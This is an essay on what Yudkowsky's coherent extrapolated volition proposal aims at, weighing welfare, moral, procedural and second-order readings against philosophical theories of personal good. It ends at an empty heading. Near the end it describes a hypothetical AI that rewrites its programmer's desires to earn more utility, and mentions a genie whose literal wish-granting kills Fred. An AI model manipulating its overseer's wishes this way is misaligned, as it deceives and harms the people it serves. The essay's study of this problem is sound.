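# What coherent extrapolated volition aims at: people's good, what is right, or a fair settlement

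## What the 2004 proposal says and why its aim is unclear

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do once somebody knows how to build one safely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it forward in 2004, in an essay for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had grown impatient with plans that began from a short list of moral principles, because whoever wrote the list might be wrong and the AI would then impose the error on everyone. Under CEV, the AI instead predicts what human beings would want if they were better informed, reasoned better and were closer to the people they wish to be, and it acts on those predicted wishes where they agree.

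Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, splits building a safe superintelligence into three problems: keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a goal framework that doesn't accidentally wipe out the species. CEV addresses only the second. Yudkowsky thinks the third is the hard part (an AI trained to make humans smile might tile the solar system with tiny smiley faces), and the proposal assumes it has been solved. Later writers classify CEV as "indirect normativity", which means giving an AI a way to find its goal instead of stating the goal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it among the early versions of that idea.

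The essay gives several justifications for CEV. It would help people, leave room for morals to improve, and stop a handful of programmers from deciding everyone's future. If no single course of action satisfies all of these, it matters which one is the main aim, and Yudkowsky never quite says.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a simple example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

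A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open the boxes, hand over B, slip the diamond into A, destroy A with a flamethrower, or let Fred learn from the error. Simply handing over box A doesn't count as help. Yudkowsky gives four accounts of why not:

- Fred would be disappointed by box A and happier with box B.
- Fred would look back on choosing A and wish he had chosen B, whereas B would leave him satisfied.
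- Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and named A only because of his guess.
- If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

Yudkowsky offers these as several ways of stating one problem. They lead to the same verdict in the diamond case, but they aren't equivalent. Suppose box A contains a piece of cut glass good enough that Fred will never find out it isn't a diamond. He goes home happy and regrets nothing, yet he wanted a diamond and would have picked box B had he known. It is then unclear whether the trouble with box A is that it makes Fred's life go worse or that it isn't what he was after. A theory of helping eventually has to specify which, but Yudkowsky's diamond example doesn't require that choice.

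In the essay's next example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and he faces the much harder question of what the code of a safe superintelligence should look like. To answer it, he would need years of study and would have to answer moral questions he can't yet ask, and different possible Freds would probably end up writing different AIs. Still, some of his present wishes are already relevant. He wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

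Extrapolation is the calculation that leads from Fred as he is today to answers like these. Yudkowsky points out that a program isn't an extrapolation just because someone calls it one. Somebody could use the name for a procedure that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Yudkowsky defines humanity's CEV in a single long sentence, which he describes as poetic. Each phrase stands for something the AI has to compute.

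"Knew more" means having the missing facts, as in the diamond case. "Thought faster" covers reasoning. For example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to include thinking smarter.

The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" allows the extrapolation to change a person's motives to fit his own ideals. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and the rest is rationalization. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the predicted Fred is horrified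 by his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. He uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what, being human, they wish they were.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" brings other people into the extrapolation. The AI shouldn't model the person Fred would become alone in a padded cell, partly because that would be unrealistic, and partly because Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include social forces "contributing to niceness". Including social life because it makes people nicer comes close to assuming something about what a good person is like, whereas telling Fred where the diamond is assumes nothing of the kind.

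The remaining phrases govern what the AI does with the wishes it has predicted. It acts where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", and leaves options open where humanity's course depends on decisions not yet made. It acts where wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might counter a minor, confused one among 60%. The definition also applies to itself. The AI counts only those desires that a person would want it to count, and it may rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that.

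In *Re: Collective Volition*, a mailing-list message from the same year, Yudkowsky (2004) corrected a reader who thought the extrapolated wishes were data to help the AI figure out what humans want, after which it would have to work out how to get there. He replied that the AI defines itself as an approximation to those wishes. His later restatement on the explanatory website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, drops growing up together from the idealization and leaves three conditions: people know everything the AI knows, they can think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and they know themselves perfectly and have better self-control.

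### How far to trust an extrapolation

Some extrapolations deserve more trust than others, and Yudkowsky introduces a few rough measures, most of which he expects to replace with better ones.

Spread is unpredictability, as when the best available model might give someone a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person won't want the banana if it arrives but will complain indignantly if it doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person. At short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, the wish would seem obvious, but only after long education and argument. At long distance, the wish would be incomprehensible to the person. Dropping the murder of Steve is a medium-distance case.

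Coherence is strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement to counter it. It increases with the number of people who agree, the strength of their feeling and how settled their philosophy is. Yudkowsky wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create, and the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's far-future selves place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to urge people to fill their lives with them.

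When spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. In a later clarification, which LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI may act only on the parts of an extrapolated volition that cohere, not that the whole volition will.

### A first procedure, and an essay that aged in two days

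One of two things Yudkowsky had in mind for CEV was a standing arrangement in which an AI keeps consulting humanity's idealized wishes and acting on them. He calls this a "Nice Place to Live" and sketches it as a world with background rules few enough for people to learn and open enough for them to understand. The rules would leave the details of individual lives alone.

His other idea is the initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs. The AI uses it to ask humanity what to do next, and the answer could be "its own superintelligence, optimization process, legislative procedure, god, or constitution". That answer might not involve extrapolating anyone's wishes. Yudkowsky wants to keep the rules for a pleasant world out of the first procedure. He argues that they are complicated guesses, that they matter only if people want to live in such a world, and that they may be hard to remove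 once they are built in.

He noticed the difference late. The essay opens by promising that its contents will stay current until about the end of June 2004, and adds in brackets that they lasted two days. Further on, Yudkowsky admits that he had been running the two purposes together when he wrote the first version, and he moves his rules about coherence and influence, compromise included, mostly over to the Nice Place to Live. He left the older passages standing to show that he was still working things out, and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. (He didn't. The Arbital page defends it at length, though as a goal for a later AI and not for the first one anybody builds.)

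As a result, no single sentence from the essay can settle what the proposal aims at. A sentence about what CEV is for may describe the first procedure, the world that might follow it, or a view that Yudkowsky had dropped by the time he published. He notes, for example, that he phrased his argument from moral growth for the Nice Place to Live, but that it also applies to the initial dynamic.

### Seven motivations

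The best evidence is the part of the essay where Yudkowsky lists his reasons. There are seven:

1. Defend humans, the future of humankind and humane nature. This covers the six billion people then alive, the far larger number who might follow, and the things people love, from compassion to mischief.
2. Encapsulate moral growth. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless. Some present custom may be as bad, and the AI should look far enough ahead to find it.
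3. Spare humankind an eternity of wishing that the programmers had done something else. Rival plans, Yudkowsky complains, have no escape clause in case their principles are wrong.
4. Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind. Programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else.
5. Give people no motive to fight over the initial dynamic. Yudkowsky works out what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted not to ruin the future, and then follows the advice himself.
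6. Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny. As people grow wiser their ordinary votes would come to match their volitions, and direct voting could take over.
7. Help people.

Numbers 1 and 7 are about help. Moral growth and the fear of regret are about getting things right, or at least being able to correct a moral mistake. The other three are about fairness and power, meaning who decides and whether anyone has grounds to object.

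This sorting is rough. Humane nature, as Yudkowsky describes it, includes the wish to be better people, so even the first item involves some moral growth. A motive to fight is as much a practical danger as an injustice, and even a perfectly fair arrangement might provoke a war. Keeping humankind in charge fits worst, because it concerns humanity's control over its own future more than how influence is divided among people.

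Yudkowsky doesn't rank the seven, and his later page on Arbital is no more decisive. There he presents CEV as the answer to how one helps a large group of people, as what follows from asking what "right" means, as "just about the least jerky thing you can do", and as an ideal that people can accept in advance while disagreeing about nearly everything else. He explains that advocates think all these lines of argument lead to the same place. This is a substantial claim, and testing it requires some idea of where each argument would lead on its own. It is therefore still worth asking which one is the aim, even though the question may seem pointless if they all agree.

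### Three questions that run together

Part of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: which wishes go into the calculation, how the AI combines them, and what standard we should use to judge the result.

The first two have had careful attention. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates standing (whose views count), measurement (how designers find out what those views are) and aggregation (how they combine many views into one). Extrapolation is a kind of measurement. Baum argues that designers must settle all three at the start rather than leave them to the AI, because any process that reconsiders who gets a vote must already have voters. American women, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky had conceded the general point in 2004: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

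None of this supplies a standard for the result. Baum shows this by comparing two reasons for consulting everybody. One is that people should have a say in what affects them, and the other is that crowds are wise and reach better results. The second reason requires a measure of what is better. If the measure is the crowd's own view, the argument is circular, and if it is something else, the designers have brought in a moral view of their own, which consulting everybody was supposed to avoid. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise separates choosing a target from finding out what people want, and cites an argument by Baum and Slavkovik that aggregating preferences can simply move the normative choices somewhere else.

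One reply is that CEV needs no outside standard. *Position* (2026), which proposes that AI follow human aspirations within fixed limits, calls CEV "volitional all the way down", meaning that the criterion of a correct result is still what humanity would want. That seems right as a description of how CEV works, but it doesn't explain why anybody should care about satisfying that criterion. Yudkowsky himself doesn't treat the criterion as final. Asked whether his moral philosophy is to want what everyone else wants, he says no, and adds that he would decline to help people get some things even if they wanted them coherently.

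### Four readings and a test

The 2004 essay contains lines that fit at least four different answers to the question of why humanity's extrapolated wishes matter.

On the welfare reading, CEV succeeds if it finds and serves what is good for each person. Yudkowsky writes that the intention is "to actually help humans", and LessWrong's short introduction to CEV describes an AI that acts in people's best interests.

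On the moral reading, CEV succeeds if it finds and does what is morally right. Yudkowsky says that all he can do is take the reply he would give after extrapolation "and call it the right answer". A companion page on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety discussion, develops this into a theory of what "right" means, but distinguishes that theory from CEV as a plan for an AI.

On the procedural reading, CEV succeeds if it treats everyone's extrapolated wishes fairly, whatever the outcome. Yudkowsky tells one questioner, "Implementing CEV is just my attempt not to be a jerk".

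According to the second-order reading, CEV has no target of its own and leaves the choice to humanity. Yudkowsky writes that the purpose of the initial dynamic is "to ask what solution we want". Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, similarly presents the proposal as a system for discovering what goals people would, on reflection, want machines to have.

We can't decide among these aims by quoting the proposal, so it is more useful to ask what result would count as a failure even if the procedure ran as designed. Yudkowsky raises this possibility when he asks what happens if the initial dynamic "works as designed, but not as planned". The question excludes bugs, misread brains and smiley faces, which are failures on anyone's view. He also considers a Last Judge, a person who would look once at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it, but that person would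 need a standard to judge it by.

Suppose everything works, and extrapolated humanity agrees to leave almost the whole galaxy wild and live modestly in one corner of it. On the welfare reading, this is a failure if people would have been better off with more, although a defender could reply that getting what one wants on full reflection is part of being well off. On the moral reading, success depends on whether leaving the galaxy wild is right. On the procedural reading, it depends on whether the AI gave everyone's wishes their due, however modestly people end up living. On the second-order reading, it depends on whether humanity made the choice itself or the programmers' starting procedure tilted it.

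In 2004 Yudkowsky accepts that the AI might find no agreement about anything and switch itself off. He would allow a small search over definitions of "want", but if humanity wants nothing coherent, the AI must not force an answer. On the procedural reading nobody has a complaint, since the AI has treated everyone alike. On Arbital he is less willing to accept this outcome. He argues that one could at least give the starving people pizza with a topping they like, so a method that finds no way to help a large group is probably based on a mistaken idea of what helping is. Here he judges the procedure by whether it helps, which is the standard of the welfare reading.

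## The reading on which it serves each person's good

On the welfare reading, the AI consults people's extrapolated wishes because those wishes show what is good for them. The 2004 essay gives this reading a good deal of support. Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of trying to help a man named Fred get a diamond, and the example doesn't depend on fairness or on what is morally right. Philosophers also have a long-standing theory of personal good that looks much like extrapolation. The welfare reading runs into problems when Fred wants things for other people.

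### When Fred tells the genie to stop arguing

Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds a genie in a bottle to lock it in a box under the bed, unless the genie pays attention to volition as well as to literal requests. He then considers a more courteous genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back and obey, so it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. The genie hasn't helped Fred, even though it warned him and he ordered it to go ahead.

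Human helpers should follow a different rule. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should let the matter drop, because people extrapolate each other badly and have an evolved weakness for meddling in other people's lives "for their own good". Both reasons concern the helper's defects, and neither suggests that Fred's refusal settles what would help him. Someone might reason this way if they thought that Fred has a good, that he can be mistaken about it, and that a reliable enough helper could act on it over his protests.

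Other passages support this reading. Yudkowsky fears that a procedure could run as designed and still end up "harming people instead of helping them". He wants an AI that will "shut up and help" rather than argue with humanity or hand down moral instructions. He also guesses that people would want only emergency first aid from it, and would prefer to do the rest of humanity's work themselves.

The welfare reading fits first aid best. Somebody dying of a curable disease nearly always wants to live and is nearly always better off alive, so it makes no practical difference whether the AI follows the person's wish or serves their good. Yudkowsky expects extrapolated wishes to agree most where the need is most obvious. But people's wishes and their own good differ when the AI acts on what people want for one another and for the distant future.

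### Full-information accounts of a person's good

In the philosophical theory closest to this reading, a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want for him or her. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic formula in *Methods of Ethics*. He began with Hobbes's suggestion that a man calls good whatever he desires, and objected that people want champagne even when they know it will disagree with them. They foresee the after-effects but don't feel them in advance. He concluded that a man's good on the whole must be what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. It isn't enough that he never regrets his choice, since some ways of living change a person's desires so much that he dies "a contented pig" when he might have been something better.

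Sidgwick limits the discussion to what a man desires for himself, "not benevolently for others". He also ultimately prefers another formula, on which a person's good is what that person would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. Parfit (1984) remarks in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* that people who quote the full-information formula seldom notice this.

Richard Brandt's version replaces perfect foresight with a kind of therapy. As Loeb (1995) summarizes it, a desire is rational only if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him, and the therapy might well extinguish that aversion.

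Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, comes closest to the diamond example. He takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who has full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no failures of instrumental reasoning. A+ then tells us what he would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's position. Railton's Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country, craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want himself to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, however little he fancies them. (Some critics object that advice from so altered a self may leave the actual person cold.)

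Railton asks A+ for advice rather than a report of his own wants, because the two can differ. A+ already knows everything, so he wants no more information for himself, but he may well want the ignorant A to look for some. Murphy (1999) notes that, of Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton, only Railton relies on desires about desires in this way. Yudkowsky's definition of CEV, "our wish if we knew more", doesn't specify which question the AI should ask the extrapolated Fred. A Fred who had spent years learning computer science might want a quiet office and a good library, but the hunter-gatherer would have no use for either. On the welfare reading, the AI has to ask what the extrapolated Fred would want for the actual Fred.

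### Theories of welfare or theories of value

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, connect this literature to CEV. They argue that every moral theory they consider would have consequences nobody wants if a very powerful machine implemented it literally. People's present desires are also a poor guide, partly because people know them so badly. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked men which of two photographed women was more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Very few men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred that face.

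Muehlhauser and Helm recommend working instead from the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had acquired those desires in ways they approve of. They identify this approach with "full information" theories of value, which they treat as a type of desire-satisfaction theory. They cite Brandt and Railton and name CEV as another example.

They use "value" to mean more than welfare, and they are looking for a theory that would produce a universe people truly want. They reject a pleasure-maximizing machine because people value things besides pleasure, and they count room for moral progress among the advantages of extrapolation. In one of their examples, Mary wants cake and wishes she didn't, and that wish plausibly concerns her own good. In another, a sociopath named Anthony reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. If he got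 his wish, Anthony might have to give up a good deal, and other people would most clearly benefit.

Muehlhauser and Helm use Railton's formula for what is good for one person to settle what the whole world should be like. Railton calls this non-moral good and, as Loeb notes, uses it to build an account of moral rightness. Sidgwick has one formula for a person's own good, "assuming my own existence alone to be considered", and another for good without qualification, which is what a rational being would desire with "an equal concern for all existence". CEV has a single extrapolation that doesn't separate the two. The plausibility of these accounts of personal good carries over to CEV only if whatever a person would want on reflection also benefits that person.

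### Strangers, sons and self-sacrifice

Satisfying a person's desire often doesn't serve that person's good. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. If satisfying any of a person's desires is good for that person, the cure makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. Elsewhere in the book, he imagines talking to a woman on a train and coming to want her ambitions to succeed. He knows the desire won't last, but he wants her to succeed even after he stops caring. Parfit uses this example to ask whether past desires still count, but it also shows that a sincere wish can be entirely about someone else's life.

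People also have wishes of this kind about justice, the survival of Venice (another of Parfit's examples) and how humanity will live in ten thousand years. An AI that fulfils those wishes does what people want, but it may not do them any good.

Wishing a stranger well needn't make a person worse off, but in cases of self-sacrifice the informed wish goes against the person's own good. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that theories of this type can't allow for self-sacrifice. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, quotes Overvold's example of a father with little to his name except a large life insurance policy, who gives up his life so that the money will put his four sons through an expensive college. For this to be a sacrifice, the father must act willingly, know what he is doing and end up worse off than he could have been. But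 if he acts willingly, he is doing what he most wants, and if he also knows the facts, then the full-information theory implies that he is doing what is best for him and so, absurdly, has sacrificed nothing.

A superintelligent AI could pay the college fees, so a better example is a conflict that money doesn't remove. Suppose that Ana's grown son can stay in her town or join a settlement too far away for visits or messages, and that he will do whichever the AI makes easier. If he stays, Ana will have thirty contented years near him and his children, and he will have a decent life. If he leaves, he will flourish, and she will be lonely but not wretched. Ana knows all this, has imagined both futures vividly, and wants him to go. She has no false beliefs for the AI to correct and no motive that she would like to lose.

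Extrapolation changes nothing here, so Ana's volition is for her son to go. If the AI helps him leave, it does what she wants and benefits him, but it leaves her worse off than if he had stayed. An AI that aimed only at Ana's good would have kept him at home. Perhaps she would feel too guilty to enjoy his company if he stayed, in which case, as Heathwood says of similar examples, letting him go is no real sacrifice. But she could still want him to go even if she would get over the guilt within a year.

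Heathwood thinks desire theories can survive such cases without leaving out any desires. He compares the lives by how well each would satisfy the desires Ana would have while living it, rather than by which one she prefers now. Thirty years near her family may satisfy far more of those desires, even though she now prefers the lonelier life, so the theory can count her choice as a sacrifice. This looks like a good defence of desire theories of welfare, but it doesn't help CEV, because the AI would act on what the extrapolated Ana wants, and she wants the life that will satisfy her less. An AI built to serve her welfare as Heathwood understands it would keep her son at home against her fully informed wishes.

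CEV requires broad agreement, so one mother's wish wouldn't decide what the AI does. But many parents have such wishes, and humanity might well agree that people now alive should live modestly so that later generations do better. A defender could answer that somebody still benefits. If people care about one another, Ana's wish serves her son, and other people's wishes may serve Ana. This answer works for benevolent wishes, though unevenly, because a man with many friends has his interests counted many more times than a hermit does. It doesn't work for a wish to keep promises to the dead or to leave a planet untouched, which may benefit nobody.

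### Counting only wishes about one's own life

The natural repair is to count only some wishes as bearing on a person's good. Sidgwick did this from the start by leaving out benevolence. Parfit describes a "Success Theory", which counts only desires about one's own life. Overvold counts only desires for outcomes that couldn't occur unless the person existed at the time. Ana's son could flourish whether or not she existed at the time, so on Overvold's test her wish for him has no direct bearing on her welfare.

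It is hard to say which desires are about one's own life. Parfit imagines an exile who can never learn what happens to his children. If he only wants their lives to go well, the Success Theory doesn't count that as a desire about his own life. If he worked hard to raise them well, his desire to be a good parent does count, and his life goes worse if theirs go badly because of his mistakes, even though he never finds out. By the same reasoning, if Ana wants to be a good mother, letting her son go may be partly for her own good. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, finds Overvold's restriction counterintuitive. Heathwood objects that it leaves out a fan's desire for the team to win, although the evening surely goes better for the fan if it does. Still, most full-information theorists need some restriction. Rosati (1995) observes that not everything a fully informed person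 might want herself to want is part of her good.

A defender of the welfare reading could accept a fuzzy boundary between self-regarding wishes and wishes about others. The bigger difficulty is that Yudkowsky never draws one. His filter excludes desires that the person wouldn't want the AI to count, and Ana does want it to count her wish for her son. He also lists fairness and morality among the concerns that extrapolation includes, and he uses wishes about other people to explain why volitions might agree. He writes that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other and that such hatreds cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King, however, love everyone, so their wishes add up. Limiting CEV to self-regarding wishes would remove this source of agreement and make CEV a different proposal.

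### Fred's wish to kill Steve

In the example of Steve's murder, the AI seems at first to protect Fred's good by removing a bad desire. Yudkowsky asks whether killing Steve would help Fred "considered in isolation". He says he wouldn't kill Steve for Fred in any case, because he needn't help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics.

Yudkowsky sets his own morality aside and answers from Fred's. The extrapolated Fred drops the murder because Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Sidgwick would have explained it differently. He mentions revenge as something a man may want even when he knows that "his true interest lies in reconciliation". On that view, the objection to revenge is that it harms the avenger. Yudkowsky doesn't mention harms to Fred such as prison, a feud with Steve's brothers or years of brooding.

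Yudkowsky does mention regret, suggesting that if people routinely modified themselves, Fred's horror at his former self would seem much like his regret over choosing the wrong box. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Fred would be disappointed to find no diamond in box A whatever his ideals, but he would be horrified at having wanted to kill Steve only if he had already lost some of his hatred. If he keeps the hatred, he may never regret the killing. His horror shows that the murder violates his ideals, but that would make the murder bad for him only if living up to one's ideals is part of living well. That may be true, but it is a substantive view about welfare, and Yudkowsky doesn't argue for it.

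Railton accepts the awkward alternative, allowing in a footnote that some people may have objective interests in things that others find wrong or repulsive. He would rather call such things morally bad than insist that they could never be part of anyone's non-moral good, and he warns against wishful thinking about this.

So morality does enter early, but it is Fred's own morality, and the result could change if his ideals were different. Suppose that Fred pities Steve, is ashamed of his pity, and wishes he were hard enough to kill Steve, as his clan's honour requires. Making Fred more the person he wishes he were would then lead to a murder, though more knowledge, or growing up among other people, might still prevent it. An AI that aimed only at Fred's welfare would have no reason to let his ideals affect the outcome this much.

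### Why not start with one volition per person?

If the aim is each person's good, the obvious design is to act on each person's volition separately. Yudkowsky agrees that this might make sense as a final arrangement, but he rejects it as a starting point. People would still affect one another, so the programmers would have to write rules for dividing up the volitions and managing their interactions. Volitions extrapolated one at a time could not rewrite those rules, so any mistake in the rules would last forever. He calls the individual arrangement "a one-way hatch" because humanity as a whole could turn a collective procedure into an individual one, but people inside the individual arrangement could not change it back.

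One could reply that the programmers might let people change the rules by unanimous consent, but that would already be a collective rule, and unanimity among billions is so demanding that people might never reach it. The claim that the collective version leaves a way out is more doubtful. That version can become individual only if humanity's combined volition favours the change, which does little to help someone whom the majority prefers to keep in the collective arrangement.

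Yudkowsky concedes to a libertarian questioner that he would advocate the individual version if it were possible to switch only from that version to the collective one. He chooses the collective version because it is easier to undo, not because it would do each person more good. He does also consider welfare, worrying that the individual arrangement "might not be the happiest world for us to live in". Someone who holds the welfare reading can accept all of this as a precaution against building in a mistaken theory of how to help people. The argument is therefore compatible with that reading but gives it no particular support.

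Infants are a harder case because, as Yudkowsky points out, the idea that babies will grow into adults belongs to their genes and their parents, and can't be found in a six-month-old's mind. An AI that faithfully extrapolated only a baby's volition might turn the baby into a "super-infant" instead of a grown human being. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease raise a similar problem, because they might not want what others would call rescue. Yudkowsky writes that diverting babies from growing up "seems like following philosophy off a cliff". He allows that people in the thirty-second century might disagree, and he wants humanity to settle the matter, perhaps by requiring such minds to develop to a certain point before they choose for themselves.

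Railton's method doesn't obviously help. Suppose the AI gives a baby full information and unlimited powers of reasoning, then asks the resulting mind what it would want for the baby. The answer depends on which of many possible minds the AI has built. Yudkowsky writes that extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self", but a baby's present psychology does little to single out one of these minds.

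If growing up is still good for the baby, something other than the baby's volition makes it good. Parfit would class this view as an Objective List Theory, on which some things benefit people whether or not they want them. Yudkowsky writes no such list into CEV. The baby is protected because parents and nearly everyone else want babies to grow up, and a collective extrapolation includes those wishes. But they are wishes about someone else's life. Counting only people's wishes about their own lives, to save the welfare reading from Ana's case, would therefore exclude the wishes that protect the baby.

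## The reading on which it seeks what is morally right

On the moral reading, the AI consults extrapolated wishes to find out what is right, so it has good reason to count wishes about other people's lives. Most moral views imply that Ana should want her son to flourish and that adults should make sure babies grow up safely, whether or not the adults benefit.

The 2004 essay also contains a good deal of moral language. Yudkowsky writes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over a few thousand years, and wonders how far they still have to go. His candidates for present customs that may one day look as bad as slavery include sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages and buying mass-produced tools. Elsewhere he imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition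 was a good idea if it led there. He expects something about our own future to horrify us too, because "things will get better".

This reading assumes a standard by which some morals are better than others. If American morals had changed between 1800 and 2000 without improving, there would be no reason to side with the later Americans over the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky also assures people who believe in a particular morality that they lose nothing under CEV if it turns out to be right. The extrapolation includes whatever people think about morality, so if some chain of moral logic would convince every open-minded human, the AI will find it and act on it. He doesn't expect there to be one, but says he allowed for the possibility.

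The assurance covers only moral truths that would move human beings. If something were wrong for reasons that no human could appreciate after any amount of thought, the extrapolation would miss it. Anyone untroubled by this needs a theory of what "right" means that rules out such reasons. Yudkowsky offered one four years later in a series of blog posts on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about.

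### What the word "right" names

*The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky 2008) begins with a train heading for a child strapped to the tracks. It is right to flip the switch that stops the train, so it is right to pull the string that flips the switch, and to press the button that pulls the string. Each act is right because of its result. Not all rightness can come from further results, though, because somebody can always ask why those results are right. Eventually the answer is something that people value without a further reason, such as the child's survival.

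He then describes a simple machine that plans in the same way. It searches forward from the actions open to it and backward from situations in which the child lives, and it labels whatever leads to those situations "leads-to-child-living". It has a plan when the two searches meet. There is a fact about whether pressing the button leads to the child's living, even though the label isn't a physical property of the button. Yudkowsky compares this to the fact that seventeen objects leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, although none of the objects is tagged with that remainder.

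For a human being, "right" stands for a far bigger computation. It includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, whether justice prevailed, and more than anyone could list. It also includes the arguments that would persuade the person. Yudkowsky can therefore treat someone's present values as an approximation to the values they would hold after hearing every argument, to the extent that those arguments lead to the same conclusion. On this view, ancestors who enslaved their defeated enemies could have been morally wrong by a standard they already held, provided that some argument would have changed their minds.

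Yudkowsky thinks the computation that "right" names is a one-place function, R(act), with one particular set of concerns built in. Its result depends on the act and its circumstances, but not on who is judging. If rightness were instead a two-place function, R(person, act), its result would also depend on what that person values. R(Fred, killing) might then differ from R(Steve, killing), and Fred's own result might change from one year to the next.

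He tests the claim with a pill that makes people want to kill. If rightness took two inputs, the pill would make killing right for anyone who swallowed it, since the function would use their new desires. With one input, killing stays wrong. Someone who took the pill might well kill somebody, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which sets out the same theory more formally, says that if a pill would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds, you shouldn't reason that the murders will be all right once you've taken it and that you should therefore take it.

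Hardly anyone will dispute that the pill counts as damage, but a persuasive argument also changes what people want, and Yudkowsky needs that change to count as moral discovery. In *The Meaning of Right*, he answers that the function itself determines what counts as an argument. A person who wonders whether to trust some influence on his values can judge it only by the rest of his values.

### The AI that changes what its programmer wants

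Yudkowsky came at the idea again from the direction of AI design in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). Suppose that a programmer tries to give an AI the principle "Do what I want", and gets close enough that it doesn't simply fill the universe with paperclips. The AI assigns these values to possible states of the world:

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | +20 |
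| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | +60 |

The AI gets credit only for making what the programmer wants, and more credit if he wants it badly. This gives it a reason to change what he wants. Suppose he starts out with a weak desire for X, which is hard to make. The AI can score 20 by producing twenty units of X, or it can score 60 by altering him so that he craves Y and then making thirty units of Y. If Y were iron atoms, which are very stable, the AI would destroy the world, and perhaps much of the programmer, to make the iron it had caused him to crave.

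Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can patch this design. If the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it still has a motive to make him want something it can almost certainly provide. If it must never change him, it can't talk to him, because talking to people changes them. If the rules forbid particular kinds of change, it will look for others. He traces the problem to the principle itself, because people don't think a future is good merely because those living in it want what it contains. If they did, they would ask someone to modify them to want something easy to provide.

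As a simple fix, one commenter proposed defining the programmer's values by things that happened before the AI started running. This removes the motive to tamper, since the AI can't alter the past. It is also close to Yudkowsky's conclusion that the standard should stay fixed while the programmer changes. But an AI in 1800 that kept only its programmer's opinions might have preserved slavery forever, so the standard must also include how facts and arguments would change those opinions.

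### Two calculators

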